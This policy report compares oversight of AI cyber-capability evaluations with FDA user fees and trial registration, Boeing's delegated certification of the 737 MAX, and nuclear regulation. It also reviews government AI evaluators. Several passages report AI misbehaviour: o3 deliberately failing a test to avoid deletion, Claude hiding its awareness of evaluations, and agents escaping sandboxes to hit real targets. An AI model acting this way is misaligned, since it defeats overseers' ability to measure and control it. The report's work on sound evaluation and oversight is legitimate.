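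Supporters say the fees have made reviews much faster. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reviews took more than 29 months on average in 1992, while the median is now 12 months for a standard application and 8 for a priority one. Its *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) calls this a direct result of the programme. Steven Grossman, a policy consultant quoted in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*, said the money pays for more reviewers and timely reviews but does not buy approval.

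Critics worry more about deadlines and standards than about companies buying approvals. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* cites earlier research suggesting that the repeated negotiations have given the industry more influence, expanded the faster routes to approval and led the FDA to accept weaker clinical data. The proposed new agreement includes an outside assessment of how the FDA handles first-round reviews. The Chamber supports this assessment because it thinks the agency turns down too many applications that it could ultimately approve. Speed and standards can be hard to separate in such cases, because a company may see a refusal as needless delay while a cautious reviewer may see it as a request for missing evidence.

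Neither side has isolated the effect of the fees. The Chamber compares 1992 with today, but much else has changed in 34 years, and the extra staff might have sped up reviews just as much if taxpayers had paid for them. The critics have the same problem, because Congress and patients' groups have also pressed for faster approvals. The fees quite likely do pay for faster reviews, since the FDA commits to review times in exchange for the money, but it is much less certain that they have made the FDA approve drugs it should have refused.

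For AI evaluators, the case shows that a pooled fee can stop a company from rewarding or punishing the people who judge its product, but the industry can still bargain over how those people work. The next round of bargaining is under way. The current programme expires in September 2027, and the FDA must send Congress the new agreement by 15 January, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. At an April meeting on the agreement, consumer groups raised concerns about transparency and asked for independent researchers to have access to data, according to an FDA summary (2026).

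### Registering a cyber evaluation in advance

An evaluator could register a cyber evaluation much as a sponsor registers a drug trial. Before the first run, it would file a dated plan with an outside body. The plan would specify the model version, the targets, the tools, the token budget, the number of attempts, the amount of human help allowed, and the result that would cross the threshold. The outside body could keep the plan sealed if the details would help attackers.

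For Astra, a plan like this would have required OpenAI to define the vague terms in its Critical threshold before seeing any results. Readers could then have agreed on whether the model had crossed the threshold, even if they disagreed about where to set it.

The evaluator would then have to report every run, including those it abandoned or repeated with a different budget, so that readers could tell a single result from the best of several. A reviewer outside the developer would receive the raw logs, as the FDA receives the underlying trial data, and could check them for cheating, broken tools and unrecorded hints. The logs should include failures, and the developer should not choose which logs to hand over. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI at first made that choice itself.

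Registration would have to work differently for cyber evaluations because the burden of proof is reversed. A drug trial with too few patients will often miss a real benefit, which hurts the sponsor, whereas a cyber evaluation with too few attempts will often miss a real danger, which helps a developer that wants to release the model. If a model completes an attack in 10% of attempts, an evaluator who makes ten attempts has a 35% chance of seeing no completed attack, compared with 0.5% for one who makes fifty. Registering a plan with too few attempts would make a weak test look rigorous, so the outside body would need to set a minimum for attempts, tools and budget.

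Evaluators should also be free to depart from the plan when they notice something alarming. If a model completes an attack in an unplanned run, and there is no cheating in the logs, it is capable of that attack. An unplanned analysis that turns an alarming result into a reassuring one deserves much more suspicion.

Evaluators could also use data monitoring committees. When agents left AISI's simulation and acted against real targets, someone outside the test team with the authority to stop the runs might have limited the damage.

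A register of cyber evaluations would probably need penalties from the start. Many drug sponsors still leave their results off the trial register, even though they have a legal duty to report them and need the FDA's approval for their products.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug's active ingredient stays the same for as long as the company sells it, so the results of a three-year trial still apply. A developer, however, can change a model from one week to the next. Kalkar and colleagues propose tying each finding to a particular version, set of tools and intended use, and having evaluators reassess it whenever the developer updates the model. Registering and reviewing each evaluation at the pace of a drug trial would be too slow for a model that changes often. A standard drug review takes about a year, whereas OpenAI released Astra within a month of its first warning.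 Developers and evaluators would probably need a standard plan that they could rerun within days, with a longer evaluation for major changes.

Cyber evaluations also have no equivalent of a patient population. A trial recruits hundreds of people who resemble future patients, so its average result helps predict how the drug will work for others. Ten attempts by one model on one cyber range are more like ten measurements of the same patient. If three of the ten succeed, the model's true success rate on that range could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A thousand attempts would make this estimate much more precise but would still provide little information about other networks. Nobody has a list of the world's networks from which to draw a fair sample, and attackers look for the weakest targets rather than typical ones.

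Blinding only partly carries over to AI evaluations. Evaluators can remove a model's name from the logs so that scorers don't know whose product they are judging, but they can't so easily keep the model from knowing that it is being tested. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, as O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness*. The previous model identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

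A model that recognises it is being tested can change its answers. A patient who guesses that they are taking the real drug may report feeling better, but can't decide how their tumour responds. O'Brien describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test containing a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out all the right answers, then deliberately failed the test. The researchers designed the situation to tempt the model, so it doesn't show how often models underperform in ordinary evaluations. But registering the evaluation plan wouldn't protect against deliberate underperformance, since an evaluator could follow the plan exactly and still report a score that understates the model's ability.

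O'Brien wants evaluators to have access to models' internal workings, which might reveal an ability that a model is hiding, and wants stronger safeguards after release. Drug regulators also expect trials to miss things, and the user fees now help pay for systems that collect reports of side effects after approval. A similar system for cyberattacks would be harder to run because victims often can't tell whether the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one, whereas a doctor who reports a side effect usually knows what the patient was taking.

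## How far may aircraft makers approve their own designs?

Drug companies run their own trials, but the FDA's staff judge the results. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft in the United States, leaves much of the judging to the companies it regulates. Under this system of delegated approval, an aircraft maker's own employees act for the FAA in deciding whether parts of a design meet the agency's safety rules.

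### Company engineers who act for the regulator

The FAA's predecessor began appointing private individuals to carry out some approvals in the 1940s. It extended the arrangement to companies in the 1950s, when the aircraft industry was growing too fast for the agency's staff to keep up. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the rule that created the present programme, explains that the agency also wanted to draw on what manufacturers know about their own products.

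A company with an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) sets up a unit of engineers and inspectors who act for the FAA. The company pays their salaries, but they answer to the FAA in that role, according to the law firm Adams and Reese's guide *Organization Designation Authorization*. At Boeing, designers send evidence to unit members, who decide whether it shows that the design complies. The FAA supervises the unit, and the company must also audit it. The FAA calls delegation "a privilege, not a right" and can suspend or end it.

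The FAA keeps the final decision on a new design. After reviewing the unit's work, it issues the type certificate, which approves the design as a whole. It can also reserve individual findings for its own engineers, if it has enough engineering staff.

The FAA probably did not have enough staff to oversee Boeing properly. After the 737 MAX crashes, it convened a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), counts about 1,500 people in Boeing's ODA organisation and 45 in the FAA office that oversaw it. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and some of those may have been new to the work. The office had to oversee the ODA organisation and also make the findings that the FAA had not delegated to Boeing.

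The FAA first let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, which set out how a company will show that its design complies. The agency handed over more as the project went on. By 2016 Boeing's engineers were responsible for 87% of the certification, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Their share included the plans covering the software later involved in both crashes.

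### What the flight-control software did

The MAX is an updated version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its new engines and other changes meant it risked failing the FAA's requirements for handling at high speed, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software moves the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail that tilts the nose up or down. Boeing originally intended MCAS to change how heavy the control column felt to the pilot in tight, fast turns.

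During test flights, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall, when the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and gave it much more power to push the nose down. But MCAS read the angle from only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, the software could push the nose down in normal flight, and again after the pilots corrected it.

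The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes three flights on which a faulty sensor triggered MCAS. The first was a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 28 October 2018. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the cut-out switches in the maintenance log. The next day the same aircraft crashed after MCAS pushed its nose down more than 20 times, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off in similar circumstances, killing 157.

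Aircraft makers rate each failure by how much harm it could do, and the rating determines how rare the failure has to be. Boeing rated one MCAS failure "hazardous", so its probability could be no higher than one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the system's probability of failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in certain flying conditions. The system could therefore meet the limit with a failure probability of one in 10,000. The panel thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing test flights, not for calculating whether a system was safe enough.

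Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, taking one to notice the failure and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. A pilot who took eight seconds would face twice as much movement.

The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know in advance which failure is coming. The panel found no studies that supported it, but did find a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. The Lion Air crew had no advance warning, and other alarms were going off at the same time.

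### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing's certification documents did not give the FAA a complete, up-to-date description of the MCAS software. Many were revisions of documents for the previous 737, and details of the software were scattered among them. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing also failed to submit certification documents on the software's greater power to lower the nose.

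The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment. Important assumptions stayed in the company's internal papers, and the summary arrived too late for the agency to influence the design. Boeing described MCAS in a draft of the flight crew manual but left it out of the final version. As a result, the FAA board that assesses how much training pilots need did not fully understand the system either.

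FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the change, but certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not. Courthouse News attributes these findings to the inspector general of the Department of Transportation (DOT OIG), the watchdog for the FAA's parent department. The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* says the agency had concentrated on parts of the aircraft that it considered riskier, such as the larger engines and the landing gear. The FAA at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own engineers, then passed them to Boeing's unit.

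The reviews agree on most of these facts but differ on how far to blame delegation. The international panel concluded that, with adequate FAA oversight, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety". On the MAX, however, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. DOT OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure its members were independent enough.

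The House committee's report, written by staff of its Democratic majority, goes further and blames regulatory capture, meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to regulate. Two senior Republicans on the committee had earlier stressed that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind its decisions needed re-evaluation, in a statement reproduced in Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing* (2020). Both sides can be right. An aircraft model that satisfied the rules crashed twice in five months, so following the rules was not enough to ensure safety.

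The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the engineers in Boeing's unit, and the FAA's oversight office had reached a similar finding after interviewing them. Boeing's procedures made it hard for engineers to take a concern to the FAA. They first had to try to resolve it inside the unit. They could contact the FAA directly only on technical questions about how to show compliance, and they then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. The panel presents this as a problem with the unit's working conditions, not as the cause of a particular decision about MCAS.

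### Would independent approvers have prevented the crashes?

If the FAA had replaced Boeing's engineers with its own and given them the same documents, the new engineers would have had no reason to fear Boeing's managers. But the certification plans did not mention the low-speed version of MCAS, so the new engineers would probably have approved them.

The panel believes that FAA staff who fully understood MCAS would likely have demanded a special analysis, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a way the regulations had never covered. The analysis would likely have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. The panel had the benefit of hindsight, but a regulator would want to examine a new use of a flight control even without knowing about the crashes.

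| What went wrong | Would independent engineers have prevented it? | Would better information have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's documents left out late changes to MCAS | Probably not, if they had the same documents | Probably |
| Boeing's engineers had to raise concerns inside the company first | Yes | No |
| FAA flight-test staff knew about the changes, but certification engineers did not | No, because both groups already worked for the FAA | Yes, if the two groups had shared what they knew |
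| Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds | Probably not, because the figure came from FAA guidance | Only if it included realistic evidence about airline pilots |

A lack of independence can also keep information from the FAA. An engineer who worries about how his managers will react is less likely to tell the agency that a document is out of date.

A manufacturer can still influence a regulator that has good information. By the time the FAA was testing the redesigned MAX, everyone involved knew about MCAS. After a 20-month investigation, the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. The FAA was running these tests itself, so taking the work away from Boeing's unit did not stop Boeing from affecting it.

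### What Congress changed and what the FAA gave back

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which tries to make safety reviews more independent and better informed. Under the U.S. Code section *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*, the FAA has had to approve the people aircraft designers select for their ODA units since 2022, though the companies still employ and pay these engineers. A companion section deals with interference in their duties. The act also requires makers of large airliners to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The agency may not delegate findings about a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond to that feature.

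Two of DOT OIG's 14 recommendations from 2021 were still open in June 2026. One is for the FAA to update the rule that let Boeing certify the MAX as a change to an existing aircraft, without reassessing the parts that the changes did not affect. The international panel found that Boeing had followed this rule, but that it did not adequately cover how separate changes add up and interact.

The FAA also stopped Boeing's unit from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm at the end of production that each new aircraft is safe to operate. It did this for the MAX in November 2019 and, because of production faults, for the 787 in February 2022. Inspectors who issue these certificates compare the finished aircraft with its approved design, so they won't find a mistake in the design itself, which was the problem with MCAS. Boeing kept the rest of its delegated authority, and in May 2025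 the FAA renewed it for three years.

The FAA first tried to return the certificates in August 2023. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a commentator's blog post, reports that DOT OIG found no objective criteria behind this attempt, and that the case for the 787 was based on three inspections. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and the FAA dropped the plan. That October, DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that those processes were not effective.

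From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. After eight months in which the two made comparable findings on production quality, FAA (2026) announced that Boeing would issue all certificates for both models from 20 July. Alternating weeks was a sensible test, rather like the repeat pollution measurements in Gujarat, and gave the FAA much better evidence than three inspections. But Boeing's staff presumably knew whose week it was, and the announcement includes no figures, so outsiders can't tell how close the results were.

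The FAA now appears more cautious about delegating design approval. On 3 August 2026, after almost a decade of review, it approved the MAX-7, a smaller version of the 737 MAX. FAA (2026) says that its staff performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and other novel or critical areas. The agency had relied too heavily on Boeing in these areas when it approved the original MAX.

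### Investigators who do not certify aircraft

When an aircraft crashes, the agency that approved it has an interest in what the investigation finds. The United States therefore assigns crash investigations to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which neither certifies nor promotes aircraft. The NTSB has been separate from the Department of Transportation since 1975, so it can criticise the FAA without answering to the FAA's parent department.

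Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations of the MAX crashes, which happened on their territory, and the NTSB took part because the aircraft was American. In September 2019, the NTSB recommended better flight testing of systems like MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2019). It can't force the FAA to follow its recommendations, but they have some effect. The changes the FAA required for the MAX-7, including updates to the flight-control software and crew alerts, address several requirements of the 2020 act and NTSB recommendations.

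The NTSB needs manufacturers' expertise too and lets their staff take part in its investigations as technical advisers. But it can compel a company to produce evidence, and it writes the conclusions itself. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it could not compel OpenAI to produce evidence.

The FAA once had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as keep it safe. Congress removed the duty to promote in 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people. The House committee's charge of regulatory capture concerns events long after that, so a regulator can evidently grow too close to a company even without a duty to promote its industry.

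### Who controls what the approver sees

Deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018, according to FAA figures cited by the Senate Commerce Committee. The FAA delegated heavily to company staff throughout that period. Airlines can therefore be very safe under heavy delegation, but the figures don't prove that delegation made flying safer, because better technology and training presumably helped.

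Delegation would also be hard to do without. View from the Wing estimates that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing at least 40,000. Even a much larger FAA would need Boeing's engineers to explain how the aircraft works. This dependence became dangerous on the MAX because Boeing also controlled what the FAA's engineers learned about a late change.

An AI developer has more control over what an outside evaluator knows than an aircraft maker has over what its regulator knows. The developer can change a model after the evaluator has tested it, much as Boeing changed MCAS after describing an earlier version to the FAA. But the FAA could demand documents and refuse a certificate, and an evaluator under a voluntary arrangement can do neither.

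Boeing's delegated engineers and OpenAI's embedded assessors have opposite weaknesses. The engineers worked inside the company and had a duty to the regulator, but depended on Boeing for their salaries and careers. The assessors depend less on OpenAI, but see only what it has agreed to show them. Both face restrictions on whom they can talk to. The international panel recommended that Boeing's engineers be able to contact the FAA's experts directly, without fear of reprisal. AI evaluators would need the same freedom to talk to a developer's staff.

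A government short of AI specialists might still let a developer's staff make some findings on its behalf. The panel notes that other aviation authorities decide what to examine themselves based on how critical or new it is and on past experience. Under a similar rule, a developer's engineers could score a routine capture-the-flag test, while government engineers would examine a model's first successful attack on a hardened system and any change the developer made to its safeguards since the last review.

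## Can an agency that promotes or uses a technology also inspect it?

Having government engineers test a model instead of the developer's staff removes the developer's conflict of interest, but governments have interests of their own. Ministers want AI companies to invest in their country, departments buy models for their staff, and some intelligence agencies want models that can break into computers. Nuclear power has a long record of what happens when one organisation both promotes a technology and inspects it.

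### Why Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build reactors and left the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for making nuclear weapons, encouraging commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from the dangers of both. There was a practical case for giving one agency all three jobs, because almost everyone in the country who understood reactors already worked for the AEC or its laboratories, and there was hardly any industry yet to inspect.

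The jobs came into conflict as utilities ordered larger reactors. In the mid-1960s the AEC had experts update its 1957 estimate of the worst possible accident. The new figures were far worse, and the AEC didn't publish them. It released the papers in 1973, under threat of a lawsuit. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the AEC's experts testified that they doubted its criteria for emergency cooling, which is supposed to keep a reactor's fuel from melting if the normal coolant escapes.

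By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in separate agencies. After the 1973 oil embargo, Congress also wanted one agency for research on all kinds of energy. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Weapons and reactor development went to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

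Separating regulation from promotion did not make the NRC strict. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found signs that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the agency. In 2001, NRC staff suspected that the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had dangerous cracks and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year. The agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power and no money in the plant, but its inspector general concluded that it had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner the cost of closing early.

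### How nuclear inspection works

The NRC stations its own inspectors at operating plants, usually at least two at each site. Its regulations require the operator to give them an office and the same immediate, unfettered access as a regular employee, subject to the same security and radiation checks. The operator must also make sure nobody announces an inspector's arrival. Charnock and colleagues cite this regulation as a precedent for embedded assessments, and it gives inspectors a legal right to roughly what OpenAI's Sam Altman promised AI evaluators. Another rule forbids operators to punish workers for taking a safety concern to the NRC, whereas Apollo's agreement with OpenAI requires Apollo to involve OpenAI when an unauthorised employee approaches it.

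Inspectors who spend years at one plant may come to see things as its staff do. The NRC therefore normally limits a posting to seven years and also sends inspectors from its regional offices. It bars many employees, and their spouses and young children, from owning shares in companies on a list that includes plant operators and reactor makers.

Operators pay for nearly all of the NRC's budget through hourly charges for reviews and inspections and annual charges for each licence. The money goes to the Treasury, and Congress decides what the agency may spend. Like a drug company, an operator can't use its fees to reward or punish the person who inspects its plant.

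The NRC publishes its inspection reports and grades safety findings by colour, from green for the least serious to red for the most serious. It publishes less about security. The public can learn that a plant had a significant security problem, but not the details an attacker would need to exploit it.

Security inspections include mock attacks, in which a team tries to break into a plant while the NRC watches how the guards respond. These exercises resemble tests of an AI model's safeguards. In 2004 the industry's trade association hired a security firm, Wackenhut, to supply the attackers. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at nearly half of the country's nuclear plants, so its attackers would often be testing its own guards. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, warned that this raised doubts about the attackers' independence. The NRC allowed the arrangement but kept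 responsibility for designing and judging the exercises. This limited Wackenhut's ability to skew the results through lenient judging, but gave less protection against attackers who didn't try very hard.

The industry also inspects itself. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends in teams that include engineers from other companies' plants. The teams give each plant a confidential grade, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. The NRC can see the institute's reports, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency does not have to release reports the institute gives it voluntarily.

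Secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid with these visitors. The visitors also have a reason to be strict, since an accident at one plant could lead to the closure of others. AI developers may share that interest to some extent, because an attack by one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them. But the nuclear reviews supplement the work of a regulator that can shut a plant down, whereas a confidential review among AI developers would operate without one.

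### The regulator at Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut the power to its cooling systems. Three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission, which reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that the regulators had become captives of the industry.

The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. The commission found that NISA and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site's ground level could cause a total loss of power, but NISA did not make the company act. Regulators had earlier told operators that they did not need to plan for a long loss of power, and then asked them to write the justification for that decision.

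The commission also criticised how NISA handled sensitive information. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for explosions and fires that could disable large parts of a site. NISA learned of these measures but did not pass them on to Japanese operators. The commission thought the accident might have been prevented if Tokyo Electric had known of the measures and put them in place.

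In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with a new authority outside the economy ministry and restricted the new authority's staff from later moving to ministries that promote nuclear power. These changes dealt with two of the ties, but the commission had also found that NISA relied on the operators for expertise it lacked, and moving the agency to another ministry could not fix that.

### The White House and the NRC since 2025

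Donald Trump has meanwhile increased the president's control over the NRC. In February 2025 he ordered agencies that Congress had made independent to submit their significant rules to the White House for review. In May he ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, with the help of the White House budget office and the administration's cost-cutting team. The order also required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its assumptions about the harm from low doses of radiation. In June he dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a reason.

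The administration argues that the NRC has become so cautious that it denies the public the benefits of nuclear power, and that its hourly fees reward slow reviews. It notes that only two of the reactors the agency has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. It wants to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. Some of this concern is bipartisan. In 2024, before Trump returned to office, Congress told the NRC to change its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

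Critics, including former NRC chairs, reply that commissioners who can lose their jobs for disagreeing with the president can't judge safety freely, and that the industry depends on public trust in the regulator. They also argue, reasonably, that licensing was not the main delay for the two reactors, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The reactors received their licences in 2012 after about four years, but took more than a decade to build.

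A second order of May 2025 bears more directly on the 1974 split. It set up a programme in which the Energy Department authorises privately built test reactors without an NRC licence, and it aims to start up at least three by 4 July 2026. The NRC must also create a faster route for designs that the energy or defence departments have tested. In January 2026 the public broadcaster NPR reported that the Energy Department had cut hundreds of pages from its requirements for these reactors and shared the new versions with companies before the public saw them. As before 1974, the agency that wants the programme to succeed is also deciding whether its reactors are safe, although the department has long overseen its own research reactors and small test reactors can do less harm than power stations.

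### The parents of three AI evaluators

The three best-known government evaluators of AI all belong to larger bodies that also promote the technology.

| Evaluator | Parent body | How the parent promotes AI | How the evaluator gets access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Seeks investment from developers; backs British AI companies | Voluntary agreements |
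| CAISI | US Department of Commerce | Promotes exports of American AI | Voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Funds computing centres and AI research | Legal power to demand it |

AISI is part of a ministry that has signed agreements with several of the companies whose models AISI tests. On 14 February 2025, the day AISI changed its name from the AI Safety Institute, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using its models in public services. In July 2025, it reached an agreement with OpenAI that covered public services, possible investment in British infrastructure, and closer technical work with AISI. The ministry also set up a unit with up to £500 million to support British AI companies, although AISI does not test most of these companies' models.

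A minister negotiating an investment would prefer AISI not to embarrass the investor during the talks. Nothing published suggests that a minister has interfered, and AISI's unflattering comparison of Astra with earlier OpenAI models is some evidence that it is free to criticise. The ministry can more easily influence what AISI studies. In its early lessons, AISI listed societal impacts among its four priorities, including how far AI can manipulate people's beliefs. When ministers renamed the institute, they announced that it would focus on security and not on bias or freedom of speech. There was a reasonable argument for concentrating on the gravest dangers, but ministers did not need Parliament's consent for the change because no law defines AISI's task.

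AISI also depends on developers' consent, and in the same early lessons it described itself as a "constructive partner" to them. The phrase is accurate, since AISI helps them find holes in their safeguards. An NRC inspector may help an operator in the same way, but can return even if the operator did not find the inspection helpful.

### CAISI's move towards the White House

CAISI has a weaker position. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department, and the department runs a programme to promote exports of American AI. NIST (2026) announced in August that it had joined the Genesis Mission, a national programme to accelerate AI innovation, through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure. CAISI is not one of those centres, but the same leaders are responsible for both.

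In a September 2025 evaluation, CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones, on cyber tasks among others, and found that the Chinese models lagged behind. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the result as proof that American AI dominates. The finding may well have been right, but a department that uses such results to promote American AI has a reason to commission more tests of foreign models and to be slower to publish bad news about American ones.

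CAISI has since stopped publishing its findings on the safety of AI systems, according to an Associated Press report of 8 November reproduced in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Its director was hired and fired within days in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director of CAISI.

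CAISI has still published some guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that CAISI wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber defence agency, CISA. They cover what developers should do when agents escape their operators' controls during training or testing, including how to confirm containment before restarting them. The guidance is useful after the year's incidents, but the public can't learn from it how any particular model behaved.

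The administration has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, following Trump's order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language, but the change in its reporting line matters more. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, head of its science office, and Sean Cairncross, then national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. Two former officials, who asked not to be named, later told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been instructed to report informally to a White House office.

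The intelligence services also have a growing role in this arrangement. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force that coordinates federal work on AI. By late November Clayton was also temporarily running the national cyber director's office, according to Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026). If the reporting line described in October is still in place, some of CAISI's senior staff now report to Clayton.

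Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Supporters of the move think that being closer to the president could give CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. A finding that reaches the president quickly may do more good than one from a neglected office, but an office that answers to him will find it harder to publish results that contradict him. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) reports that the force will consult consumers and public interest groups as well as AI companies. The president says the force's purpose is to keep America in the lead.

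It is also unclear what the administration wants government evaluators to do. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that, under a voluntary accord they signed in September, developers will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and a committee to oversee compliance should meet by 31 January 2027. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies are setting up or hiring their own evaluators.

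CAISI also has a conflict of interest because it develops tests with Scale AI, which Meta partly owns. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the first result, a set of 600 chemistry questions on which Scale has tested about 30 models. Scale kept the data private because models can learn the answers to public tests. That is good practice, but a company partly owned by one developer now holds the questions for a government-backed test of that developer and its rivals. There is no sign that Meta has seen the questions, but a rival would want more assurance of that than Scale's word.

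### What legal powers add in the EU

The European Commission's AI Office depends less on developers' goodwill. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, require access to a model to evaluate it, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The Commission can require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

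These powers address two weaknesses of AISI and CAISI, since a developer that closes the evaluators' account or ignores their results now risks a penalty. But the Commission still has an interest in the industry. It funds computing centres to help Europe catch up in AI, and the AI Office has units for innovation as well as safety. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, whose government has repeatedly attacked EU rules on technology companies. A commissioner might hesitate to restrict an American model during trade talks, even if the evaluators' report was clear. The act also doesn't cover AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

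### Agencies that want the capability they measure

The conflict is sharper for an agency that attacks computers itself, such as the NSA. The government set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities under an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process as a licence.

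A developer that offered the full 30 days would provide about 21 working days, just enough to meet the 20 that AEF-1 often considers necessary. But the public can't tell what the government does with that time. The White House declared the voluntary framework final on 3 August without releasing the document or the measures it uses, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

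The NSA protects American government networks and breaks into foreign ones, and its director traditionally also commands the military's cyber forces. The agency should want developers to fix every flaw that a model finds, but its offensive work gives it a reason to keep some flaws secret. The order does provide for defence through a clearinghouse where agencies and companies work together to find and patch vulnerabilities. But the NSA takes part in the clearinghouse, and outsiders can't see whether it shares everything it learns.

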